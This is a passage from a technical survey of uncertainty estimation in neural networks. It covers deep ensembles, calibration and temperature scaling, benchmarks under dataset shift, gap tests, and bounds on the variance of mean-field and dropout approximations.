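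The reply answers the objection in principle, but tuning works only with data on which a wrong rate can be detected. With 10,000 measurements, a spread of 0.10 instead of 0.01 changes the total variance at $x=1$ from 1.0001 to 1.01. This raises the negative log-likelihood by about 0.000025, which is far too little to detect with a validation set of ordinary size. At $x=100$, the same mistake gives an epistemic error bar of 10 instead of 1.

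### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave up on the posterior altogether. They trained several ordinary networks, usually five, from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Each network has two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x)+\frac{(t-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

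so a network can predict more noise for some inputs than for others. The ensemble's predicted variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, the same sum that Kendall and Gal compute from draws of a posterior. All members train on the full data set, because giving each a random resample made the results worse. An optional extra step also trains the networks on slightly altered inputs, chosen to increase the error, in order to smooth the predictions.

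Thodberg had already used an ensemble of networks in 1993, adding the disagreement among its members to his error bars. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues claimed only to be the first to examine whether uncertainty estimates from such ensembles matched those from approximate Bayesian methods.

The training procedure does not guarantee that the members' disagreement equals the posterior spread, though the two can be close. In the two-weight model without weight decay, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have variance 1, the members disagree by 0.71 at $x=0$ and 1.41 at $x=-1$, which are the correct posterior values, because the random start acts as the prior. But with any weight decay and enough training, all members converge to the same weights and no longer disagree at any input. Osband, Aslanides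 and Cassirer made a similar criticism of ensembles trained on resampled data in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), because such ensembles have no source of uncertainty apart from the observed data. Their remedy was to add to each member a random network that stays fixed during training.

### The UCI regression benchmark

Hernández-Lobato and Adams assembled ten regression problems of the kind that the University of California, Irvine (UCI) distributes, with between 308 and 515,345 examples. They used one hidden layer of 50 units for most of them, trained on a random 90 percent of the data, tested on the remaining 10 percent and, except on the two largest sets, repeated this for 20 random splits. The later papers on dropout and ensembles copied the protocol, so their scores on Boston housing, with 506 examples and 13 inputs, can stand side by side:

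| Method | Root mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Graves's variational method | 4.32 | 2.90 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 3.01 | 2.57 |
| Dropout at test time | 2.97 | 2.46 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 3.28 | 2.41 |
| One network with learned noise | 3.17 | 2.55 |
| Five networks, disagreement only | 3.09 | 17.28 |

The gap between dropout and the ensemble is no larger than the dropout score's standard error of 0.06. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had to use a standard error of 0.25 in their comparison, because Gal and Ghahramani had at first reported standard errors that were 4.5 times too large. The order also depends on the length of training, since dropout scored 2.39 and moved ahead of the ensemble after ten times as many passes.

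The single network with learned noise has no distribution over weights and no epistemic uncertainty, yet it scores about as well as probabilistic backpropagation. On another of the ten problems, the energy efficiency of buildings, it reached 1.61, against 1.99 for dropout and 2.04 for probabilistic backpropagation. Those two methods assume constant noise, so a good part of the ensemble's lead on that problem comes from describing the noise better. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, disagreement between networks without a noise term. On a data set of song release years, 80 percent intervals built from disagreement alone contained only 20 percent of the targets. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, the disagreement was about a fifth of their typical size, and adding it to a correct noise term would have widened the error bars by only 2 percent.

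A random split makes this almost inevitable, since it draws test examples from the same distribution as the training examples. In Boston housing, each test set has about 51 examples. For any one input variable, the expected number of test examples above the highest training value is about 0.11. Counting both ends of all 13 variables, on average at most about three test examples fall outside the training range on at least one variable. Because the score is an average over all 51, a method could report absurd error bars far from the data with almost no effect on its score.

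The benchmark can detect some differences in epistemic uncertainty. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the Boston experiment without dropout, the negative log-likelihood rose from 2.46 to 2.59. The squared error also rose, but by the rough calculation used above for the relevance vector machine, this accounts for only about 0.03 of the change. However, the dropout rates were 0.05 or 0.005. At the lower rate, all 50 hidden units stay on in more than three quarters of the passes, so most of the error bar must come from $1/\tau$, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data.

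### Entropy on unfamiliar images

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested networks on inputs unlike the training data. They trained on MNIST digits and measured the entropy of the predictions on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. Both the ensemble and dropout had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose as they added networks, but dropout still classified many letters as digits with near certainty. They found the same pattern when they trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of animals and vehicles. When they mixed digits with letters and kept only predictions above a chosen confidence, the ensemble made far fewer mistakes at high confidence than dropout, which still made many.

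These tests support the claim that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than dropout, at least for the dropout rate of 0.1 used on the digits. The evidence consists of histograms and accuracy curves for a few pairs of very different data sets. Calibration of the class probabilities isn't defined on the letters, because none of the ten digit classes is correct. Ovadia and colleagues later examined ensembles under milder shifts.

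When the individual networks are confident, the entropy rises only if they disagree. Five networks that each choose a different digit reach an entropy of about 1.6, out of a maximum of 2.3 for ten classes. If all five choose the same digit, the entropy stays near zero, as it did for the letter I, on which the networks agreed most because it looks like a 1.

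## Benchmarks under changed data, 2017 to 2026

The tests of 2015 to 2017 hardly measured calibration outside the training data, because their test examples either resembled the training examples or had no correct class. Later benchmarks used changed inputs that still had known labels, such as blurred photographs of cats and trucks, so researchers could count how often predictions made with 90 percent confidence were correct.

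### Overconfident classifiers and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University, compared an older 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.53 percent, compared with 4.85 percent for the older one, because its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Calibration also tended to be worse in networks that were deeper or wider, or that were trained with batch normalisation (a technique that rescales activations during training) or weaker weight decay, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved causes.

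Their proposed mechanism is that a network that already classifies almost every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the negative log-likelihood on test data got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's outputs $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

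$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the outputs for three classes are 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.82 at $T=2$. The user picks the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out validation data. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same. Adjusting this one number reduced the modern network's calibration error from 16.53 to 1.26 percent, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet (1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) from 5.48 to 1.86 percent. A more flexible correction with a matrix of parameters overfitted the validation data and raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 percent.

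With two classes, temperature scaling replaces $f(a)$ with $f(a/T)$, which has the same form as MacKay's moderated output $f(\kappa a)$, except that $T is the same for every input, while $\kappa$ depends on the input and falls where the weights are uncertain. Temperature scaling therefore corrects the average overconfidence on the validation data but gives no information about where the network lacks data.

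Suppose a network's activation is always 4 in favour of the class it predicts, so its confidence is always 0.98, and it is right 90 percent of the time on validation data. The best temperature is 1.82, which lowers the confidence to 0.90 and closes the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the same network is right only 60 percent of the time on blurred images, and its activation is still 4, the same temperature reduces the gap only from 0.38 to 0.30.

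Among later networks, larger ones do not seem to be more overconfident. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, cites work from 2022 in which larger models appeared better calibrated. Recalibration, however, remains unreliable under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration methods help current models on ordinary test images and mild corruptions, but can make calibration worse when the shift is severe. For ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, they greatly reduced the calibration error on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, the error was higher with recalibration than without it.

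### The 2019 shift benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. They rotated and shifted MNIST digits, and distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of intensity. They also used newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA and 37 million online advertising records. In the advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

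They compared a single network, with and without temperature scaling, with an ensemble of ten networks, dropout at test time and variational inference with independent weights. Two cheaper variants applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The table gives the expected calibration error over the altered versions of each test set, first the median and then the upper quartile:

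| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | no result | 0.254 / 0.254 |
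| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

The quality of uncertainty estimates generally gets worse as the shift increases. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that this happens regardless of the method, but Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found two methods on ImageNet whose calibration improved at the mildest level of corruption. This can happen when a classifier is underconfident. If its average confidence is 70 percent and its accuracy is 80 percent, a shift that lowers accuracy by ten points without changing confidence can remove the gap.

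The ensemble was clearly the most robust method on photographs under strong shift. Its upper-quartile error on ImageNet was half that of dropout and a third of the single network's. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. The ensemble had no such lead elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median error, and on the advertisements the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although its Brier score was better over most of the range. On MNIST, variational inference had the worst accuracy on clean digits but was the most robust when the digits were moved.

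A method could be better calibrated and still give worse forecasts. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the single network's median calibration error but a worse median Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733.

Temperature scaling kept some of its benefit on shifted photographs. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the median calibration error by about 60 percent but the upper quartile by less than 40 percent. On the advertising data it made the network's calibration worse.

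The methods ranked differently again on completely unfamiliar inputs. When Ovadia and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to the CIFAR-10 networks, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, so it would have ranked first on that measure alone. In the DNA test, they trained networks on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on data that included sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65 percent of the predictions it made with at least 90 percent confidence were correct.

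The benchmark is stronger evidence about the particular approximations it tested than about Bayesian networks in general. Variational inference was so hard to train that the CIFAR-10 version had random weights in only one layer of each block, and Ovadia and colleagues never got it to work on ImageNet. The last-layer variants fix all the earlier weights. If those earlier layers turn a distorted image into features that look like a familiar class, nothing in the last layer's input would make its prediction less certain. This may be why these variants did worse than an ordinary network on the newsgroup posts.

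### Referring patients to a doctor

Two medical benchmarks measured whether uncertainty leads to better decisions. Both used the task of detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the eye. Angelos Filos and colleagues, in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), proposed that the network refer its least certain cases to an expert, and warned against relying on the UCI problems. Neil Band and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), tested networks under two realistic shifts, one to photographs from a different country and the other to disease more severe than in the training data.

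The referral measure is the network's performance on the cases it keeps, as a function of the share it refers. Suppose a network misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients and refers the 200 it is least certain about. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the referred cases include about 20 of the mistakes, and accuracy on the rest stays at 90 percent. If they include 80, accuracy on the rest rises to 97.5 percent.

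This measure is much closer to what a clinic needs than calibration error is, but it depends only on the order in which the network ranks its cases. A clinic can tolerate badly scaled probabilities if it refers a fixed share of its patients, but not if it uses a fixed threshold, such as referring everyone below 90 percent confidence. If the network is confidently wrong about a severe form of the disease that was absent from its training data, those patients will not be referred to a doctor.

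Mucsányi and colleagues computed a similar measure for 18 methods on unshifted ImageNet images, averaging accuracy over all possible shares of rejected images. All but one method scored above 0.91, and few beat an ordinary network that used its own class probabilities, so a Bayesian method had little room to improve on these images.

Under data shift, uncertainty estimates on ImageNet remained almost as good at identifying mistakes even as accuracy fell below 25 percent, whereas on CIFAR-10 they deteriorated along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because ImageNet's training images are much more varied. The methods ranked quite differently on the two data sets in nine of the thirteen tasks, so results on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to larger problems.

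### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that ensembles did best in the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues because they were the better Bayesian approximation. Ovadia and colleagues had counted ensembles among the non-Bayesian methods, so their results seemed to count against Bayesian networks. Networks that start from different random weights end up at different optima, all of which fit the data well, and averaging their predictions roughly approximates averaging over the posterior. The Bayesian methods in the benchmark covered this variety less well. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov also treated ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020).

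*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for scoring rodent sleep under changes in genotype, laboratory and species. Methods that combined several optima did best. Averaging over weights generally improved accuracy and calibration on the changed data but made only a modest difference on unchanged data.

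But averaging helps for a reason that has nothing to do with Bayes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, point out an exact relation for the Brier score $B$, where $f_i$ is the forecast of member $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average forecast:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M B(f_i)-B(\bar f)=\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

The variance here is the variance across members of each class's predicted probability, summed over the classes. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The averaged forecast of 0.7 scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 equals the variance. An ensemble therefore has a better Brier score than the mean of its members' scores whenever the members disagree, whether or not they resemble draws from a posterior.

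Abe and colleagues then asked whether an ensemble offers any benefit that a better single network doesn't. An ensemble of four residual networks had the same Brier score as one wider network, both on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newly collected version of its test set (0.210). Their gains over a single small network were also correlated across images, at 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

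The extended comparison covered 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Among single networks, performance on the original test data largely predicted performance on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend in accuracy, log-likelihood, Brier score and a calibration measure based on squared gaps. The usual expected calibration error showed hardly any relation between original and shifted data, so this kind of test cannot show whether ensembles follow the same trend on that measure.

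This is compatible with the 2019 results of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks and found no better accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shift. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that performed equally well, whereas the wider network of 2019 did not perform as well as an ensemble. Doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. Abe and colleagues accept that training a single network to match an ensemble can be hard, and they still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a model.

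Their other experiment challenges Wilson's reading more directly. The members of an ensemble disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same for both kinds of image. In an example where they could compute the posterior exactly, its variance was still higher on shifted data after the corresponding adjustment. They conclude that the members of an ensemble are not true draws from the posterior, though they say their results "neither agree nor disagree" with the Bayesian reading as a whole.

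This adjustment holds fixed a quantity that also rises under shift. The result shows that disagreement adds little information about these images beyond a single network's own probabilities. Disagreement could still be useful for inputs on which every member is confident, such as the letters in the earlier test on digit classifiers, because all the shifted images in this experiment belonged to the training classes.

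Wilson also argued that an ensemble behaves like a posterior because its members converge to the same solution when the posterior concentrates on one. But the members of an ensemble trained with weight decay can converge to the same solution while the posterior stays wide, as in the two-weight model.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) takes a third position, that ensembles average exactly over a posterior whose prior is learned from the data. The evidence, which MacKay maximised over a few weight-decay constants, is the average of the likelihood over the prior. If any prior is allowed, the evidence is highest when the prior puts all its mass on the weights that fit best. These weights all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and an ensemble of best-fitting networks is a sample from it.

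The argument makes ensembles Bayesian in a very loose sense. Calibration is guaranteed only if the true weights are drawn from the prior, and there is no reason to expect this when the prior is built around the training data. The evidence also doesn't determine how to divide probability among weight settings that fit the data equally well. This division matters most away from the data, where the settings give different predictions, and in an ensemble it depends on the random starts and the training algorithm.

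These performance tests cannot measure how closely an ensemble approximates the posterior under an ordinary prior. That requires comparing the ensemble's predictions with those from accurate posterior samples, as researchers later did using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Separating noise from ignorance

Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether the entropy-based split separates epistemic uncertainty (the disagreement between weight settings) from aleatoric uncertainty. An image with a high estimate of one nearly always had a high estimate of the other. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution over forecasts. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

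Some correlation between the two uncertainty estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet and a network should be uncertain about them for both reasons. Mucsányi and colleagues, using a different formula to split the uncertainty, estimated that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the methods.

A small calculation suggests one cause. Suppose that a classifier has two equally plausible weight settings, whose activations are one unit above and one unit below an average $a$. The disagreement about the activation is always the same, but the entropies are not:

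| Average activation | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| $a=6$ | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The softmax flattens out at high activations, so both uncertainty estimates shrink when the network is confident. If an unfamiliar input happens to produce a high activation, both estimates will be low unless predictions differ greatly between weight settings.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the estimates on the tasks they are meant for. For epistemic uncertainty, the task was to distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from moderately corrupted ones. Other summaries of a method's forecasts often did this better than the disagreement among them, which is the measure theory recommends. The best-performing method was a detector based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes, but it had been trained on the same corruptions at the same intensity.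 Its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger. A similar method that had not been trained on the corruptions came last, with an AUROC of 0.675.

The measure of aleatoric uncertainty was how much human annotators disagreed about the label. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation with this disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46. The specialised detector had no correlation with it, which is desirable here because the detector responded to unfamiliar inputs but not to ambiguous ones. Pairing the detector with an ordinary network's probabilities gave two uncertainty estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. Similarly, in the sleep study by Sørensen and colleagues, averaging over weights often helped to detect unfamiliar recordings and artefacts, but not to find the recordings on which human scorers disagreed.

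### Epistemic uncertainty that shrinks in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied network size and training set size together. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and rise with more weights, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten small networks and, separately, networks with dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

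On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, but also with more hidden units. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. As a result, when they used it to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC for these networks fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. It also fell below 0.5 for small networks with a lot of data, for unknown reasons. Detection worked well for large networks with a lot of data, which is the usual situation in practice.

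The paper's subtitle describes this as "an issue of Bayesian Neural Networks", but the experiments cover only ensembles and dropout. The expectation about network size is also doubtful, because Neal had shown that a properly scaled prior converges to a fixed Gaussian process as the network grows, so exact epistemic uncertainty should settle at a finite, nonzero level. The collapse at small sample sizes may also be partly due to training. Each network made a fixed number of passes through its data, so networks with fewer examples received fewer updates and may have had less chance to become different from one another.

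Kirsch offers another explanation, which starts from ensembles of ensembles. If $M$ networks make up each group and the user measures only the disagreement between group averages, that disagreement disappears as $M$ grows. For regression this is the familiar rule that a mean of $M$ independent values has $1/M$ of their variance. The uncertainty still exists inside the groups:

$$\text{total disagreement}=\text{disagreement between groups}+\text{disagreement within groups}$$

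Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on photographs of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting these photographs slowly declined. He suggests that a wide network is a hidden ensemble because each layer averages over many units. Comparing several wide networks would then miss the disagreement inside each one, just as comparing groups does.

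To test this, Kirsch took one wide network trained on MNIST and searched for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified the digits well. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as a real ensemble of the same width. But their averaged predictions were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. With large pretrained image classifiers, sub-models obtained by removing a final averaging step ranked uncertain images better in some respects but had a worse calibration error. Kirsch calls the results mixed and says they do not prove the mechanism. The search also rewarded the subsets for being different, so their disagreement is weak evidence that it existed before the search.

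He also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, which he says implies that all random starts lead to the same function. This conclusion requires an extra condition, such as outputs that start at zero. In this limit a network acts like a model that is linear in its weights, and such a model can keep its random differences wherever the data do not remove them, as the two-weight model does without weight decay.

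Epistemic uncertainty can shrink without hurting the detection of unfamiliar inputs. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, the predictions of wider networks differed less from one another on every data set, including pictures of clothing, yet the AUROC for detecting the clothing rose slightly. AUROC depends on how the pictures rank by uncertainty, not on the size of the scores. A fixed threshold chosen for a smaller network would therefore have missed more of the clothing pictures when applied to a larger one.

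### Satellite images and engineering data in 2026

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) criticizes most of the field for having long evaluated calibration methods on data from the same distribution as the calibration set. The 2026 results show why this matters for regression as well as classification.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured the coverage of predictive intervals on seven data sets. Without shift, Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles covered 96 percent of the targets on average and at least 92 percent on every data set. Conformal methods, which set the width of their intervals from errors on held-out data, covered at least 94.6 percent on every data set. The methods did not differ significantly on a combined score for width and coverage ($p=0.23$).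 Coverage fell under a soft shift and fell sharply under a hard one, where no method that answered every query maintained its nominal coverage. The guarantee behind conformal methods assumes that new data resemble the held-out data, so it no longer applied.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined large pretrained models for images of the Earth, with cloud as one of the shifts. For one model under heavy cloud, temperature scaling changed the expected calibration error only from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of output layers helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. This may be because a Gaussian process can return to its prior uncertainty when an input has little covariance with the training data. It can do this for a clouded image only if the layers below still give the image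 unfamiliar features.

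## Uncertainty in gaps between data, 2018 to 2026

In a gap test, the tester removes a middle slice of the inputs, trains on the data on both sides and checks whether the error bars widen inside the slice. The tester then compares them with the held-out targets to see whether they are about the right size. This avoids the difficulty of measuring, for example, how far a blurred photograph lies from a set of sharp ones. MacKay's robot arm data had a gap of this kind, and his error bars grew slightly in it.

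Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, first fitted networks with one input and 50 tanh units to two clusters of noisy points from a sine wave. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gave error bars that were narrow at the clusters and wide between them, and MacKay's formula gave similar ones. Variational inference with a full covariance matrix also gave wider error bars in the gap, though they were slightly too wide at the data. Variational inference with independent weights gave error bars about as narrow in the gap as at the clusters. HMC used the same kind of network, so this failure came from the approximation, not the model.

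### Gap splits of the UCI problems

The usual random splits of the UCI regression problems put hardly any test examples in gaps between training data, so Foong and colleagues made "gap splits". For each input variable, they sorted the data set by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest.

On seven of nine problems, independent weights and MacKay's formula scored about equally well. The other two were energy, on the efficiency of buildings, and naval, on the condition of a ship's propulsion plant. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units:

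| Method | Naval, random | Naval, gap | Energy, random | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights only | −5.48 | 260 | 1.12 | 105 |
| Variational, independent weights | −5.79 | 385 | 0.82 | 100 |
| Variational, full covariance | −3.37 | −2.18 | 1.76 | 9.2 |
| Laplace, MacKay's formula | −6.40 | 15.7 | 0.82 | 6.5 |
| Laplace, sampled weights | −3.19 | −2.20 | 2.77 | 14.1 |

Independent weights did not visibly protect against overconfidence. For Gaussian forecasts, a score of 385 on naval implies that the typical error was about 28 times the error bar. With ReLUs, the independent-weight network scored 1,962, worse than the ordinary network's 886. The energy results are less certain, because a few splits dominate the average and the two largest scores have standard errors more than half their size.

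Foong and colleagues conclude that only MacKay's formula did well on the random splits and avoided catastrophic failure on the gap splits. The comparison is fair, but the formula's score of 15.7 in the naval gaps means its errors there were typically six to seven times its error bars, so it was far from calibrated. Two other methods did better in those gaps, but with a trade-off. On naval's random splits, the full-covariance method scored 2.4 nats worse than independent weights. If both were calibrated on those splits, its error bars must have been about eleven times as wide. Such a model is safer in a gap because its error bars are wide everywhere.

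The last two rows of the table use the same Gaussian over the weights. MacKay's formula treats the output as linear in the weights, whereas sampling runs the real network with weights drawn from the Gaussian. The extra approximation surprisingly helps, and a network with two weights, $y=uvx$, suggests why. If the data fix the product $uv$ at 1 and the most probable weights are $u=v=1$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same small amount hardly changes the fit, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction. A large step in that direction, to $u=2$, $v=0$, ruins the real network's fit but leaves the linear formula's output unchanged.

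The failure on the naval data set recurred in later work. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) used five of the gap data sets and found that both ordinary training and variational inference failed completely on naval. The paper's correction makes uncertainty grow with distance from the data, and it helped most where variational inference was most overconfident.

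### Better scores from worse approximations

An approximation can also score better on a gap test because it is wrong about the posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained networks on noisy points from the curve $y=0.1x^3$, with inputs from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4. Probabilistic backpropagation and HMC gave the same average prediction, but HMC's error bars were much wider in the gap. Across inputs from −4 to 4, probabilistic backpropagation had the better negative log-likelihood, 0.25 against 0.42 for HMC.

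The prior allowed much wigglier functions than this cubic. HMC's wide error bars in the gap correctly reflected that such functions also fitted the data, but they worsened its score because the true curve happened to pass smoothly through the gap. A forecast with exactly the right mean but an error bar three times too wide scores 0.65 nats worse at each test point. The gap covers a quarter of the range, so the average worsens by 0.16 nats, close to the observed difference.

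On a different curve the ranking reversed. Yao and colleagues took $y=-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$ between −6 and 6 and left only two training points in the middle third. Some of their results were:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.40 | 86% |
| Ensemble | 6.65 | 84% |
| Dropout | 5.99 | 60% |
| Variational, some correlations between weights | 26.7 | 64% |
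| Variational, independent weights | 41.1 | 46% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 106.8 | 32% |

Probabilistic backpropagation had beaten HMC on the cubic, but it was now the worst of all the methods. When a test uses only one true curve, narrow error bars look excellent if that curve happens to stay inside them, so a fair test of calibration in gaps would need many curves.

Yao and colleagues describe the model in this second problem as calibrated, but HMC's intervals covered 86 percent of the targets instead of 95. If coverage was 95 percent in the two well-sampled thirds, it was about 68 percent in the middle third. So even a careful approximation to the posterior can produce error bars that widen in a gap but are still too narrow.

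### The limits of independent weights

These experiments do not show whether better training could have fixed the independent-weight networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that in some cases it could not. Both of their negative theorems concern a fully connected network $f$ with one hidden layer of ReLUs and its epistemic variance $\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]$, which excludes the noise.

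The theorem on independent weights assumes that every weight and bias has its own independent Gaussian distribution. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ and a point $r$ on the straight line between them, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

- The segment from $p$ to $q$ passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$.
- The segment crosses the plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle, for some input variable $x_d$, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

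Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)]\le\operatorname{Var}[f(p)]+\operatorname{Var}[f(q)]$$

The theorem on dropout assumes that dropout acts on the hidden units and not on the inputs. The variance $\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]$ is then convex in $x$, so on any line segment it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints.

Suppose a network has one input, with clusters of data at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ and a variance of 0.01 at each. Between the clusters, the variance can be at most 0.02 with independent weights and at most 0.01 with dropout. The error bar can therefore rise from 0.10 to 0.14 with independent weights, but it can't rise at all with dropout. If the exact posterior has an error bar of 1 in the middle of the gap, the error bar is too small by a factor of at least seven with independent weights and at least ten with dropout.

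The theorems hold for any prior, amount of data or fitting method, because they depend only on the form of the approximate distribution. To check this, Foong and colleagues skipped Bayesian inference and trained networks directly to match a variance curve with a bump in the middle. With one hidden layer, both kinds of distribution gave too little variance near the origin and too much farther out.

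#### Why the bound holds

The network's output is $f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b$, where $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$ and $a_i$ is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $i$. The law of total variance splits the variance of $f(x)$ into a part from the outgoing weights $w_i$ and a part from the incoming weights.

For fixed incoming weights, the outgoing weights contribute

$$\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\operatorname{Var}[b]$$

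Each $\psi(a_i(x))^2$ is convex along any line, because it is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, or is the mirror image of this. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex. With dropout on the hidden units only, the incoming weights are fixed and no other terms contribute, which proves the theorem on dropout.

With independent Gaussian weights, the incoming weights contribute $\sum_i\mathbb{E}[w_i]^2\operatorname{Var}[\psi(a_i(x))]$. These terms need not be convex. But along the lines that the theorem allows, the variance of each unit's output is larger on one side of the origin or plane than at the mirror-image point on the other, and it grows with distance on the side where it is larger. Each unit's variance at $r$ is therefore no greater than its variance at whichever of $p$ and $q$ lies on that side. Summed over the units, the contribution at $r$ is at most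 the sum of the contributions at $p$ and $q$.

The theorem's bound depends on where the line lies relative to the origin. If the clusters lie at $x=2$ and $x=4$, the theorem gives no bound at $x=3$, even though only the origin of the scale has changed. Users usually centre their inputs, however, and Foong and colleagues found similar overconfidence on lines between random clusters in five dimensions. For whole regions, the bound weakens quickly with dimension. Inside a box centred on the origin, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at its corners. With the 14 inputs of the naval dataset, the box has 16,384 corners, so a variance of 0.01 at each corner allows a variance of about 164 in the middle.

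#### Why the weights have to be correlated

Consider a network with two hidden units and fixed incoming weights,

$$f(x)=w_1\,\psi(x+1)+w_2\,\psi(x)$$

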